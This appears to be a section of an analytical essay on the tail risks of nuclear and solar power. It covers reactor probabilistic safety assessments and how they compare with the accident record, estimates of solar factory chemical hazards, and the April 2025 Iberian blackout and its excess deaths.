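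### Whether solar's losses could have such a tail

The Fukushima accident cost several times as much as building the plant, because it emptied towns and shut down reactors across Japan. If a storm destroyed a solar farm, the owner would lose the panels, but the neighbours would not have to move. A design fault in a popular inverter could cost a great deal to fix across millions of sites, but most such faults would not kill anyone.

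The stock of toxic chemicals at a solar factory and the number of people nearby limit how many people an accident could kill, regardless of how accident sizes are distributed below that limit. *Final report on Severe Accident Risks including Key Indicators* (Burgherr, Eckle and Hirschberg, 2011) judged solar's worst credible accidents to be very small.

The factory accidents described earlier provide a rough check. The six at Ulsan, Yokkaichi, Xuzhou, Butibori and the Malaysian plant killed between two and six people each. If deaths in accidents killing at least two people followed a Pareto distribution with the nuclear exponent of 0.55, the chance that all six accidents would kill six people or fewer would be only about 1.5%. With an exponent of 1, which is still heavy-tailed, the chance would be 13%. The accidents are therefore evidence against a tail as heavy as that of nuclear losses,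 but they don't rule out a heavy tail. They also provide no evidence about failures of a different kind.

Grid failures are the main exception to the local limit. When one part of a grid fails, the load shifts to other parts, which may then fail too, so the number of people affected depends on the size of the grid. In a population of 50 million, about 1,400 people die on an ordinary day. If a blackout affected all of them and raised the death rate by a tenth, it would cause about 140 extra deaths a day, and the toll would pass 1,000 in just over a week. If it affected 500 million people, the toll would pass 1,000 within a day. Only the blackout risk that solar adds counts against it, but the small size of individual solar installations doesn't limit the harm from a failure that spreads.

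### Frequency and size on one graph

A frequency-consequence curve plots a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, usually per unit of electricity, on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold increase. A Pareto tail appears as a straight line with slope −α, and a thinner tail bends downwards. Burgherr and colleagues' formula correctly adds up accidents with N or more deaths, although they describe their curve as the frequency of accidents with "at most N fatalities".

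We can calculate a few points on the curves for nuclear and solar power from the accidents already described. The figures are accidents per 100,000 TWh, and the nuclear columns include only Chernobyl and Fukushima.

| Deaths in one accident | Nuclear, if Chernobyl killed 16,000 | Nuclear, if Chernobyl killed 433 | Solar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| 100 or more | 2 | 2 | 0 |
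| 1,000 or more | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Solar's rate of 24 accidents per 100,000 TWh comes from three factory accidents in 12,500 TWh. Its curve starts above the nuclear one and drops to zero after six deaths. By the rule of three, the absence of accidents with higher death tolls is still consistent with a rate of up to 24 per 100,000 TWh.

Burgherr and colleagues fit a Pareto tail to the larger accidents to extend a curve beyond the worst accident on record. For coal in poorer countries outside China, the worst accident between 1970 and 2008 killed 434 people. Their fitted curve gives 990 deaths for an accident that happens once in 20,000 GWe-years. A mining disaster of that size is plausible, since explosions killed 1,099 miners in France in 1906 and 1,549 in China in 1942, though Burgherr and colleagues consider both irrelevant to modern mines.

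This method needs many accidents, so it works for coal but not for nuclear or solar power. Neither nuclear nor solar has a long enough record to show how often an event occurs if it happens once in 20,000 GWe-years, because even nuclear power has produced only about 11,400. Burgherr and colleagues drew their nuclear curve from a model of a new French reactor and placed it beside fossil-fuel curves based on recorded accidents. The nuclear curve depends on the accuracy of that model, while the fossil-fuel curves depend on actual accidents up to the worst one recorded and on a fitted tail beyond it. Readers can easily miss this difference.

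For their hydropower curve for rich countries, Burgherr and colleagues took the frequency from the only severe dam accident in those countries during the period, and the range of death tolls from eleven accidents elsewhere. They left out the Banqiao disaster, which was the largest accident and the best evidence of how many people a dam failure could kill. Dams in rich countries may well be safer, which is a reason to lower the frequency of failures, but it doesn't show that a failure above a crowded valley would kill fewer people.

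## Modelling nuclear accidents and checking the models against the record

In the early years of nuclear power there were hardly any serious accidents to count. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated how much harm the worst accident could do, but not its probability, because nobody knew how to work that out. In 1972 the Commission asked a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities as well. About 50 large American plants were running by the time the team finished, and none had released much radioactivity. The team therefore explained in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

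The method works because the parts of a reactor fail much more often than the reactor as a whole. A plant has about 20,000 safety components, according to *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk assessment. Pumps, valves and generators break down often enough for engineers to count the failures and calculate how often a dangerous combination will occur. This calculation is called a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), or a probabilistic risk assessment in the United States. Rasmussen's was the first full-scale assessment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

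### Three levels and an event tree

A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) has up to three levels. Level 1 estimates the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. Level 2 estimates how often a large amount of radioactivity then escapes from the containment building early in the accident. Level 3 models how the radioactivity spreads downwind and estimates the deaths and the area of land contaminated.

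Most countries require the first two levels, but few analysts carry out the third. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger note in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* that the American regulator had sponsored no new level 3 work since 1990. Estimating whether an accident would kill 1,000 people or empty a region requires a level 3 analysis, so analysts who want the frequency of catastrophic failures usually have to use the frequency of large releases as a proxy.

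An example shows how the first two levels work. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once every 20 years, or 50,000 times in a million reactor-years. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel still gives off heat, so the cooling pumps need electricity. The plant has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that outside power won't return before the fuel melts. If the fuel melts, there is a 10% chance that the containment building will fail too.

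An event tree follows every branch from the first fault and multiplies the probabilities along each one. If the generators fail independently, both will fail one time in 2,500 (1/50 × 1/50). The middle column of the table uses that figure.

| What happens after the power cut | Per million reactor-years, independent failures | Per million reactor-years, 5% of failures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one generator starts | 49,980 | 49,932 |
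| Both fail, but outside power returns in time | 18 | 61 |
| The core melts and the containment holds | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| The core melts and the containment fails | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The 1 in 50 comes from a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. A generator might have a faulty starter 0.8% of the time, a blocked fuel line 0.4% of the time, and be out of service for maintenance 0.8% of the time. Any one of these is enough to stop it, so the analyst adds the probabilities to get about 2%. If a failure requires several faults at once, the analyst multiplies their probabilities instead.

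Multiplying is correct only if the faults are independent. Suppose that 5% of generator failures have a cause that stops the other generator too, such as contaminated fuel. Both generators then fail from a shared cause 0.1% of the time (5% of 2%), and from separate faults another 0.036% of the time. Core damage becomes 3.4 times as frequent, as the last column shows.

Shared causes also limit how much extra equipment can help. A third generator would make core damage 50 times rarer if all failures were independent, but would reduce its frequency by only about a quarter if the shared causes stopped all three generators.

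The largest errors come from leaving something off the tree. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood disables the generators and cuts off outside power for days. That would add about 100 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, 15 times as many as everything else in the example. An analyst who left out the flood would miss nearly all the risk, even with perfect data on the generators' reliability. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where the earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami flooded the generators.

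### What the Reactor Safety Study claimed

Rasmussen's team had reason to be careful, because earlier engineers using similar methods had often calculated failure rates far lower than those seen in practice. The team of 60 spent three years and about $4 million on the study. They analysed two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used 140,000 combinations of release size, weather conditions and nearby population to estimate the harm.

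The 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core melt would occur once in 20,000 reactor-years and that most core melts would cause fewer than one death. Its executive summary estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, and gave the same chance for a meteor killing that many in an American city.

This comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. In the same summary, the team predicted that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 after 30 years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident is one in 10,000 per year. By the team's figures, then, an accident that would eventually kill more than 1,000 people was at least 100 times as likely as the meteor.

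The sponsors had also wanted reassurance. According to *Your Book Review*, James Ramey, one of the atomic energy commissioners, said in 1973 that he would oppose publication if the study showed even one death. Rasmussen's team did publish predicted deaths, including 3,300 early deaths in an extreme case, but most readers saw only the summary.

### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the newly formed Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the basic method sound. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had said that the true probability could be up to five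 times higher or lower. Lewis and colleagues thought this range was too narrow but didn't offer another.

Their most striking example of shared failures is Rasmussen's estimate of the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to insert when a boiling-water reactor shuts down. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. All three will fail once in a trillion attempts if rods fail independently, but once in a million if 1% of single failures involve all three. Rasmussen's team had no good way to choose between these figures, so they took the geometric mean, one in a billion.

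Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in 2 million, 500 times the procedure's result. Engineers also had some real evidence about shutdown systems, because operators testing a German reactor of American design had found the whole system out of action. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, lasting perhaps two weeks before a monthly test revealed it, means that the system would be unavailable about six of every 100,000 times it was needed, which is four to five times the study's estimate.

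Some of the study's errors made reactors look more dangerous than they were. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to foam insulation. The fire damaged cables that controlled the emergency cooling, the kind of shared failure that an event tree can miss. But the operators found other ways to keep the fuel cool. Lewis and colleagues noted that Rasmussen's team had not accounted for this kind of improvisation, and said the omission was a major reason the study overestimated risk.

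They disagreed about accidents that nobody had thought of. Some members expected these to add little to the total, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a physicist in the group, doubted that such a calculation could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

On 18 January 1979 the Commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress its response, which withdrew the Commission's endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer regarded the study's overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. The Commission still wanted its staff to use the method more widely, especially to compare accident sequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission insisted, in reply to a letter written five days later, that it had not withdrawn its support for the study as a whole. The MacNeil/Lehrer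 Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme broadcast that month, observed that the retreat came just as the Carter administration was trying to speed up the approval of new plants.

### Three Mile Island ten weeks later

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. Lewis and colleagues had put American experience with such reactors at several hundred reactor-years. If the total was 500, the study's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years implies a 2.5% chance of a melt by then. The top of its error range, one per 4,000, implies a 12% chance.

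This is a harsh test because it stops the count just after an accident. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with no further core melt, and at the study's rate there was a 22% chance of at least one core melt in that time. The American record suggests a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the study's estimate but still inside its error range. One accident is too little evidence to show that the estimate was wrong, or that Lewis and colleagues were right to call the error range too narrow.

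The accident at Three Mile Island supported the study's account of how reactors fail. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came not from the sudden rupture of a large pipe, on which many safety engineers had concentrated, but from small leaks, human errors and "transients" (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down). The accident involved all three: a pump failed, the relief valve leaked and the operators misread the situation. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the team's finding.

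The study was also right that a core melt need not kill many people, since the containment at Three Mile Island held. The team had also identified a weakness in certain check valves as the largest contributor to core-melt risk in one type of reactor, and this finding led the affected plants to deal with the weakness by 1978.

The team had judged that earthquakes and fires added very little to the total risk, but Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced, and Fukushima later supported their doubts. A PSA can be very useful for finding the weak valve in a plant even when its estimate of total risk is badly wrong, because the comparison between two valves often doesn't depend on whether the analyst has included every earthquake.

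### Testing the totals on the world's reactors

In a wider test, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger compared typical PSA results with accidents worldwide. Estimated core damage frequencies for ordinary water-cooled reactors ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 reactor-years, and estimated frequencies of large releases were about ten times lower. The researchers used the high end of each range to make the estimates as likely as possible to match the accidents that had occurred.

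They counted three core-damage accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) and two large releases, treating Fukushima's three damaged reactors as one event. They put total experience at 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The table uses the lower figure and then the 20,500 reactor-years the world's reactors had reached by early 2026. The percentages are Poisson probabilities of at least as many accidents as occurred.

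| Accidents | Observed | Expected in 10,000 reactor-years (chance of at least the observed number) | Expected in 20,500 reactor-years (chance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core damage | 3 | 1 (8%) | 2.05 (34%) |
| Large releases | 2 | 0.1 (0.5%) | 0.2 (2%) |
| Large releases without Chernobyl | 1 | 0.1 (10%) | 0.2 (19%) |

The models fit the record better after the extra years without an accident. Three core-damage accidents are now quite consistent with a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Even if the count is four, as Rose and Sweeting have it, the chance of at least that many at this rate would be 15%. But the record fits only the pessimistic end of the models' range. At one in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 0.1%.

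The result for large releases depends on whether we count Chernobyl. There is a good case for leaving it out, because the PSAs in the comparison covered Western types of water-cooled reactor, while Chernobyl's reactor had a graphite core, could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, and had no full containment building. Without Chernobyl, the record has a single large release in 20,500 reactor-years, which is unremarkable. Strictly, we should also leave out the operating years of reactors of Chernobyl's type, but those years are too few to change the answer much.

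Defenders of PSA can also reply that most PSAs leave out some hazards, so it is unfair to test them against accidents from every cause. Even the well-known *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covered five plants but included accidents with external causes for only two. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger add that a typical PSA covers one reactor at a time, ignores sabotage and used-fuel pools, and assumes that the operator takes safety seriously. Fukushima involved three reactors, a tsunami and a company that had decided against a higher sea wall, so on this view it shows very little about how well engineers had modelled pumps and valves.

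The reply is a good defence of the engineers, but it makes their totals much less useful for comparing nuclear with solar power. People who live near a reactor are exposed to every hazard, whether or not the model includes it. If a PSA leaves out floods, it gives only the frequency of accidents from other causes, and analysts have to add the accidents caused by floods before comparing the result with anything. According to Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, many specialists regard a PSA mainly as a basis for technical discussion between regulators and operators, not as a measure of the true risk.

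A better defence is that reactors have changed. Operators added equipment and training after each major accident, so a PSA of a plant as it stood in 2012 may be right even if the same plant was several times more dangerous in 1979. The record is still too short to confirm this. About 400 reactors have run for 15 years without core damage, which is only some 6,000 reactor-years. Even if core damage occurred on average once in 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 55% chance of seeing none in that time.

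The same paper also compares the curve of financial losses that Rasmussen's team predicted in the 1970s with 99 recorded nuclear losses. It finds that losses above $1 billion had been about 100 times as frequent as predicted. Part of this gap exists because the prediction and the record count different things. Rasmussen's team left out damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity, while the recorded losses include property damage and lost production, and come from other nuclear facilities as well as power reactors. Nearly all the damage at Three Mile Island was inside the plant, so the accident counts as a huge loss in the record but a small one by the Rasmussen team's measure.

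To explain the gap, they modelled an accident as a cascade that, at each step, either stops or continues and does more damage. The predicted curve fits a 90% chance of continuing at each step, and the recorded losses fit 95%. This difference, which they describe as an error of just 5%, halves the chance of stopping from 10% to 5% and makes an accident 15 times as likely to run for 50 steps (0.95⁵⁰ ÷ 0.9⁵⁰). Damage also grows by 10% per step in the second fit, instead of 5%. The model illustrates how a small error in each step can produce a large error in the tail, though it can't show that real accidents develop this way.

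### The chance that the calculation is wrong

All these problems limit how much weight a very low probability can bear. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

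where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A PSA supplies only P(X|A). Anyone who uses that number as the probability of an accident has assumed that P(not A) is zero.

Take a reactor for which a PSA gives one core-damage accident in a million years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysts have missed something important, and that in this case the true frequency is one in 10,000. The overall probability is then

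(0.000001 × 0.9) + (0.0001 × 0.1) = 0.0000109

or about 11 in a million per year. This is 11 times the official figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the PSA is wrong. The next table gives the answer for other assumptions, in accidents per million reactor-years.

| Chance that the PSA is seriously wrong | If wrong, one accident in 100,000 years | If wrong, one in 10,000 | If wrong, one in 1,000 |
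| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.1 | 2 | 11 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 11 | 101 |
| 30% | 3.7 | 31 | 301 |

Improving the PSA's figure from one in a million to one in 10 million would hardly change most of these numbers. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes the same point with an election. If a forecasting model puts the incumbent's chance of losing at one in a billion, a sensible person should be much less sure of the result than that, because models are wrong far more often than one time in a billion.

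Ord and colleagues collect several kinds of evidence on how often expert calculations are seriously wrong. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the best. Hospital staff give the wrong dose 1–2% of the time when administering drugs. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

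These rates don't transfer directly to reactors. A PSA has thousands of inputs and almost certainly contains some mistakes, but a copying error in the failure rate of one pump would rarely change the total tenfold. The errors that matter are missing accident sequences and overlooked shared causes. The American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 is a closer parallel to these. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15. We have no good statistics on how often a PSA contains an error of this kind, so the 10% in the example is a judgement, but 1% would be a bold estimate given what Lewis and colleagues found in the most expensive study of its day.

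Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can, in general, overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but not when the estimate is already tiny. An estimate of one in a million can fall by at most one in a million, but it could rise by a hundred times that. They also answer the objection that the formula would make everything look dangerous, since no argument is certain, not even the argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody can describe how a pencil would do it, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to cause a disaster. For a reactor, the mechanism is well known, and three accidents give us a reasonable idea of what to expect if the PSA is wrong.

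They suggest finding several arguments that could not all fail for the same reason. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, there is a 1% chance that both are. Physicists used several arguments when they assessed whether a particle collider could create a dangerous black hole. They argued that such a hole would evaporate, and that a stable one would probably keep an electric charge, which would make its effects visible elsewhere in nature. They also argued that old stars would not have survived if the dangerous kind existed. Two PSAs of one reactor give much less protection against error if both teams use the same failure data and the same list of earthquakes. A better second argument is that the reactor has a thick containment building or a remote site, which would limit the harm even if the estimated core damage frequency is wrong.

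### New reactors without a record

This matters most for new designs, whose very low risk estimates come from models alone. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comparing Nuclear Accident Risks with Those from Other Energy Sources* uses core damage and large release frequencies to illustrate how safety has improved across reactor generations. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger report that the probabilistic safety assessment for Finland's EPR gives two core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take 1.5 million reactor-years without core damage, or about 3,600 years if all 415 of the world's reactors were EPRs.

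The accident record of older reactors is still relevant to new ones, which face the same earthquakes and depend on the same kinds of companies and regulators. But designers have given the new reactors more backup cooling, stronger containment and, in the EPR, a chamber to catch and cool a molten core. Even someone who distrusts the exact risk estimates has physical reasons to expect fewer large releases.

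New designs can also have new faults, and so can slightly altered versions of familiar designs. The boiling-water reactor in Rasmussen's study had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated chance of one kind of core melt tenfold. Many similar reactors in 1975 lacked it, yet the team applied their results to those reactors too. In 2021 the operator of the first EPR to enter service, at Taishan in China, shut it down to deal with damaged fuel rods. Nobody was hurt, but the reactor had begun commercial operation less than three years earlier.

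The argument-failure formula can combine the model with the record. If large releases are ten times rarer than core damage, the model implies 0.2 large releases per million reactor-years for the EPR. An EPR can produce about 12 TWh a year, so this is about 0.0016 per 100,000 TWh. The recorded rate for all reactors is 2 per 100,000 TWh, more than 1,000 times higher. The table shows the combined rate for different levels of trust in the model, assuming that the recorded rate applies if the model is wrong.

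| Trust in the model | Large releases per 100,000 TWh |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.0016 |
| 99% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| None | 2 |

With 90% trust in the model, the EPR comes out ten times safer than past reactors, and with 99% trust about 90 times safer. At 90%, the model's own figure contributes almost nothing to the estimate, so lowering it further would make little difference. Someone who thinks the old record is too harsh because it includes Chernobyl could halve the fallback rate, which would lower the estimate at 90% to 0.1. The new reactor comes out safer than the old ones under almost any defensible assumptions, but concluding that it is 1,000 times safer requires near-certainty about the model.

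A small reactor limits the harm from any one accident, including a sequence of failures that nobody foresaw, because it has less radioactive material to release. A BWRX-300, for example, has less than a fifth of an EPR's electrical capacity, so it needs much less fuel. The benefit shrinks if a utility builds six of them on one site to replace a single large reactor, since a flood could then damage all six.

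Operators can check parts of a model long before they have enough experience to check the total accident rate it predicts. Suppose that 50 new plants each test two generators every month, which makes 1,200 tests a year. If each generator fails one test in 50, there should be about 24 failures a year, so a single year of testing would reveal a serious error in that failure rate. Shared failures, in which one cause disables both generators, matter most for large accidents but take the longest to check. If 5% of failures are shared, there would be only about one a year, and it would take about a decade to tell 5% from 10%.

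## Estimating solar's risks from indirect evidence

Reactor operators can check the parts of a safety model long before they can check its estimate of total risk, and analysts can also study solar power's risks piece by piece. Other industries have decades of experience with the chemicals used in solar factories, and the contents of a panel limit what it can release. Analysts can also study past failures, short of catastrophe, on grids that rely heavily on solar.

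### Borrowing the chemical industry's record

Solar factories have had too few accidents to give a reliable rate, but other industries use most of the same acids and gases. In *Accident risk assessment for Solar Photovoltaic manufacturing*, Spada, Dickey and Burgherr (2022) searched databases for accidents involving these chemicals worldwide between 2000 and 2020, at every stage from production to disposal. They divided the deaths by the amount of each chemical produced, then assigned solar a share based on the mass of each chemical used per panel.

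Hydrochloric acid accidents, for example, killed 45 people while the world produced 420 billion kilograms of the acid, or one person per 9.3 billion kilograms. Making a square metre of monocrystalline silicon panel, a common type, takes 0.922 kilograms of the acid. That area of panel produces 195 watts in full sun, but its capacity factor (average output as a share of the maximum) is 0.16, so it averages 31.2 watts. An average output of one gigawatt therefore needs about 32 million square metres of panels. Making them takes about 30 million kilograms of acid, which corresponds to 0.003 deaths.

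Those panels produce one GWe-year of electricity every year they operate. Spada and colleagues don't state a panel lifetime, and the conversion they describe counts only one year's output, which would give 0.003 deaths per GWe-year. That is too high, because panels last for decades. Kumler, of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives 30 years as the typical lifetime of a solar project, which lowers the rate to about 0.0001 deaths per GWe-year.

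Adding the other chemicals listed for this type of panel doubles the rate to 0.0002. The same calculation gives about 0.002 for panels made with copper, indium, gallium and selenium (CIGS), mainly because their manufacture uses hydrogen sulphide, a very poisonous gas. All these rates are far below the recorded rates for either technology.

But the method seems to miss most of the deaths in solar factories. It implies that making all the panels operating in 2025 would have killed about two people, if the panels were all monocrystalline. The factory accidents described earlier killed about 20. Some died in construction accidents, such as the bursting water tanks, which a study of chemicals would not include. Others died in explosions at polysilicon plants, which handle trichlorosilane. Spada and colleagues list trichlorosilane as a hazard but leave it and nine other substances out of their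 totals because they found too little accident data. The totals therefore treat these ten substances as if they caused no deaths.

The calculation also assumes that solar factories handle each kilogram as safely as the average user, and that danger rises in proportion to mass. Solar companies may be more careful than average, or less careful because the industry has grown so fast. One factory with an enormous tank may be more dangerous than ten factories with small tanks, even if the total amount of acid is the same.

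Even with perfect data, the method couldn't reveal a new kind of failure, because it only redistributes deaths from past accidents. If only solar factories used a process, other industries would have no accident record for it. The method also can't account for a grid collapse, which involves no chemicals. Finally, an average doesn't show how many people died in each accident. The 45 deaths from hydrochloric acid came from 25 accidents, but 45 deaths in one accident would have given the same rate.

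In *Risk Assessment for Solar Photovoltaic (PV)*, the thesis behind the paper, Dickey (2021) also used construction-industry rates to estimate installers' deaths. He concluded that solar had a lower fatality rate than any other energy technology in OECD countries. This is useful evidence about solar's everyday risk, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes.

### How far a chemical release could spread

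An analyst can estimate the worst accident at a solar factory by modelling how far the harm from its chemicals would spread. *Accident Risk Evaluation of Photovoltaics (PV) in a Comparative Context* (Zapata Riveros, 2010) did this with software that emergency services use to predict the spread of gas, fire and explosions. In the simulations, a trichlorosilane explosion affected only the factory, but a cloud of hydrogen selenide, a toxic gas used to make some thin-film panels, could affect people more than 10 kilometres away.

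Hydrogen selenide was one of the two most dangerous substances in the 2010 study, but the 2022 study left it out for lack of data. The danger depends on which panels people buy. Zapata Riveros expected CIGS panels to reach about 15% of the market by 2020, but all thin-film types together had only about 5% that year.

The other substance was chlorine, which usually travels in 90-ton tankers and could affect many people if one leaked. Solar accounted for less than 0.04% of American chlorine use at the time. Suppose that a chlorine leak kills 1,000 people. All the deaths count against solar if the tanker was going to a solar factory, and none do otherwise. A share of 0.04% therefore means that solar would be responsible for about one such disaster in 2,500, rather than for 0.4 deaths in each, as allocating deaths by mass would imply.

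Solar now uses a much larger share of some chemicals. At the output per square metre used above, the increase in solar output in 2025 required about 2.3 billion square metres of new panels. Making them would take about 2.1 billion kilograms of hydrochloric acid, or about a tenth of average world production in 2000–2020. Factories may now use less acid per panel, but solar's share is no longer negligible.

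### Burning and broken panels

Solar panels contain small amounts of toxic metals, which could escape in a fire. Sinha, Heath and colleagues (2018) assessed this risk for the International Energy Agency's solar research programme in *Human health risk assessment methods for PV, Part 1*. They studied lead in silicon panels, cadmium in cadmium telluride panels and selenium in copper indium selenide panels. In earlier tests, researchers had burned panels over a gas flame and measured how much of each metal escaped.

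They then used a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to estimate concentrations downwind of burning buildings with 100, 2,500 and 10,000 square metres of panels. A small fire releases less metal, but it also produces less heat, so the smoke stays closer to the ground. In every case the concentrations were below official thresholds for harm from exposures of ten minutes to eight hours. The added cancer risk was less than one in a million.

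If all 10 million people in a large city somehow breathed the worst modelled concentration, fewer than ten would be expected to develop cancer. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, there would be fewer than 100 cases, far short of 1,000 deaths. Panel fires are also uncommon. By 2013 Germany had reported 430 fires involving panels among 1.3 million installations, or about one for every 3,000.

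Broken panels could instead release metals into rainwater. *Human health risk assessment methods for PV, Part 2* (Sinha, Heath and colleagues, 2019) modelled this for a house, an office building and a large solar farm. It assumed that broken panels went unnoticed for a year, that all the rain falling on them touched the broken area, and that someone drew water from a well 25 feet from the contaminated soil. Lead and cadmium concentrations were still several orders of magnitude below American health limits, even when the yearly breakage rate was varied from zero to 100%. Warranty claims suggest the real rate is about 0.04%.

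SolarPower Europe, an industry group, helps run the part of the programme that produced these reports, so a sceptic might want an independent check. But most of their assumptions exaggerate the exposure, and the results would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a catastrophe to be plausible. The reports don't cover firefighters or every metal in a panel, and new types of panel would need their own tests.

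### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours. Solar was producing around 59% of Spain's electricity at the time, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, so the blackout is the best available evidence of how a solar-heavy grid can fail.

The cause was excessive voltage, not a shortage of sunlight. An alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, and the voltage rises unless generators or other devices absorb it. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the European grid operators' association, describes what happened when these devices absorbed too little.

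That morning, operators had damped swings in the grid's power flows, but their actions also reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the permitted voltage was close to the level at which generators disconnect to prevent damage. At 12:32:57, wind and solar generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts elsewhere a second after that.

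Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic systems cut off some customers, but this corrects a shortage of generation and couldn't stop a blackout caused by high voltage.

Solar plants contributed because many of them ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, noted that Spain had for many years required most renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. Industry groups quoted by pv Europe said the law didn't allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control. Spain changed the rule in June 2025.

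Solar was one of several causes. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than the operator had requested, according to pv magazine. Operators had to switch the grid's own absorbing equipment by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected just before the collapse. ENTSO-E board chair Damián Cortinas told reporters that "the problem is not renewable energy, but voltage control", according to Science Media Centre Spain.

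He is right that solar plants can control voltage if the rules require it. But a rule that hardly matters when solar supplies 5% of a grid's power can be dangerous when it supplies 59%. So part of the blackout should count against solar as Spain was running it, though not against solar panels in general.

The blackout also shows that plants with different owners and equipment can fail together because they follow the same rule. Counting Spain's solar plants as thousands of independent trials would have missed this risk. The blackout isn't evidence that a software fault or a hacker could disconnect every inverter at once, because neither was involved.

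### How many people the blackout killed

Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout, half of them from causes such as generator fumes and fires. The full toll was probably higher, because some people die when medical equipment stops or an ambulance comes late, and nobody records the blackout as the cause. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) uses records from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many deaths to expect without a blackout, allowing for temperature, holidays and COVID-19. It finds 167 more deaths than expected in Spain over three days (95% interval 28 to 300), and no clear increase in Portugal.

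*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar earlier estimate of 147 deaths, but its interval of −35 to 330 includes zero. One of the two studies found the largest increase among people aged 65 to 84, and the other among those over 84. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase over the full week, even in Spain, so some of the victims may have been very frail people who would have died within days anyway.

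They put the three-day increase at 2.4%, which looks like about half the correct figure. García-García and colleagues estimated 147 extra deaths, an increase of 4.2%, so Spain would normally have had about 3,500 deaths in those three days, and 167 extra deaths would be an increase of nearly 5%. The blackout lasted only about ten hours, in which about 490 people would normally die, so 167 extra deaths are equivalent to raising the death rate by about a third during the blackout. The 10% rise assumed earlier is therefore probably too low, though it is still within the study's interval.

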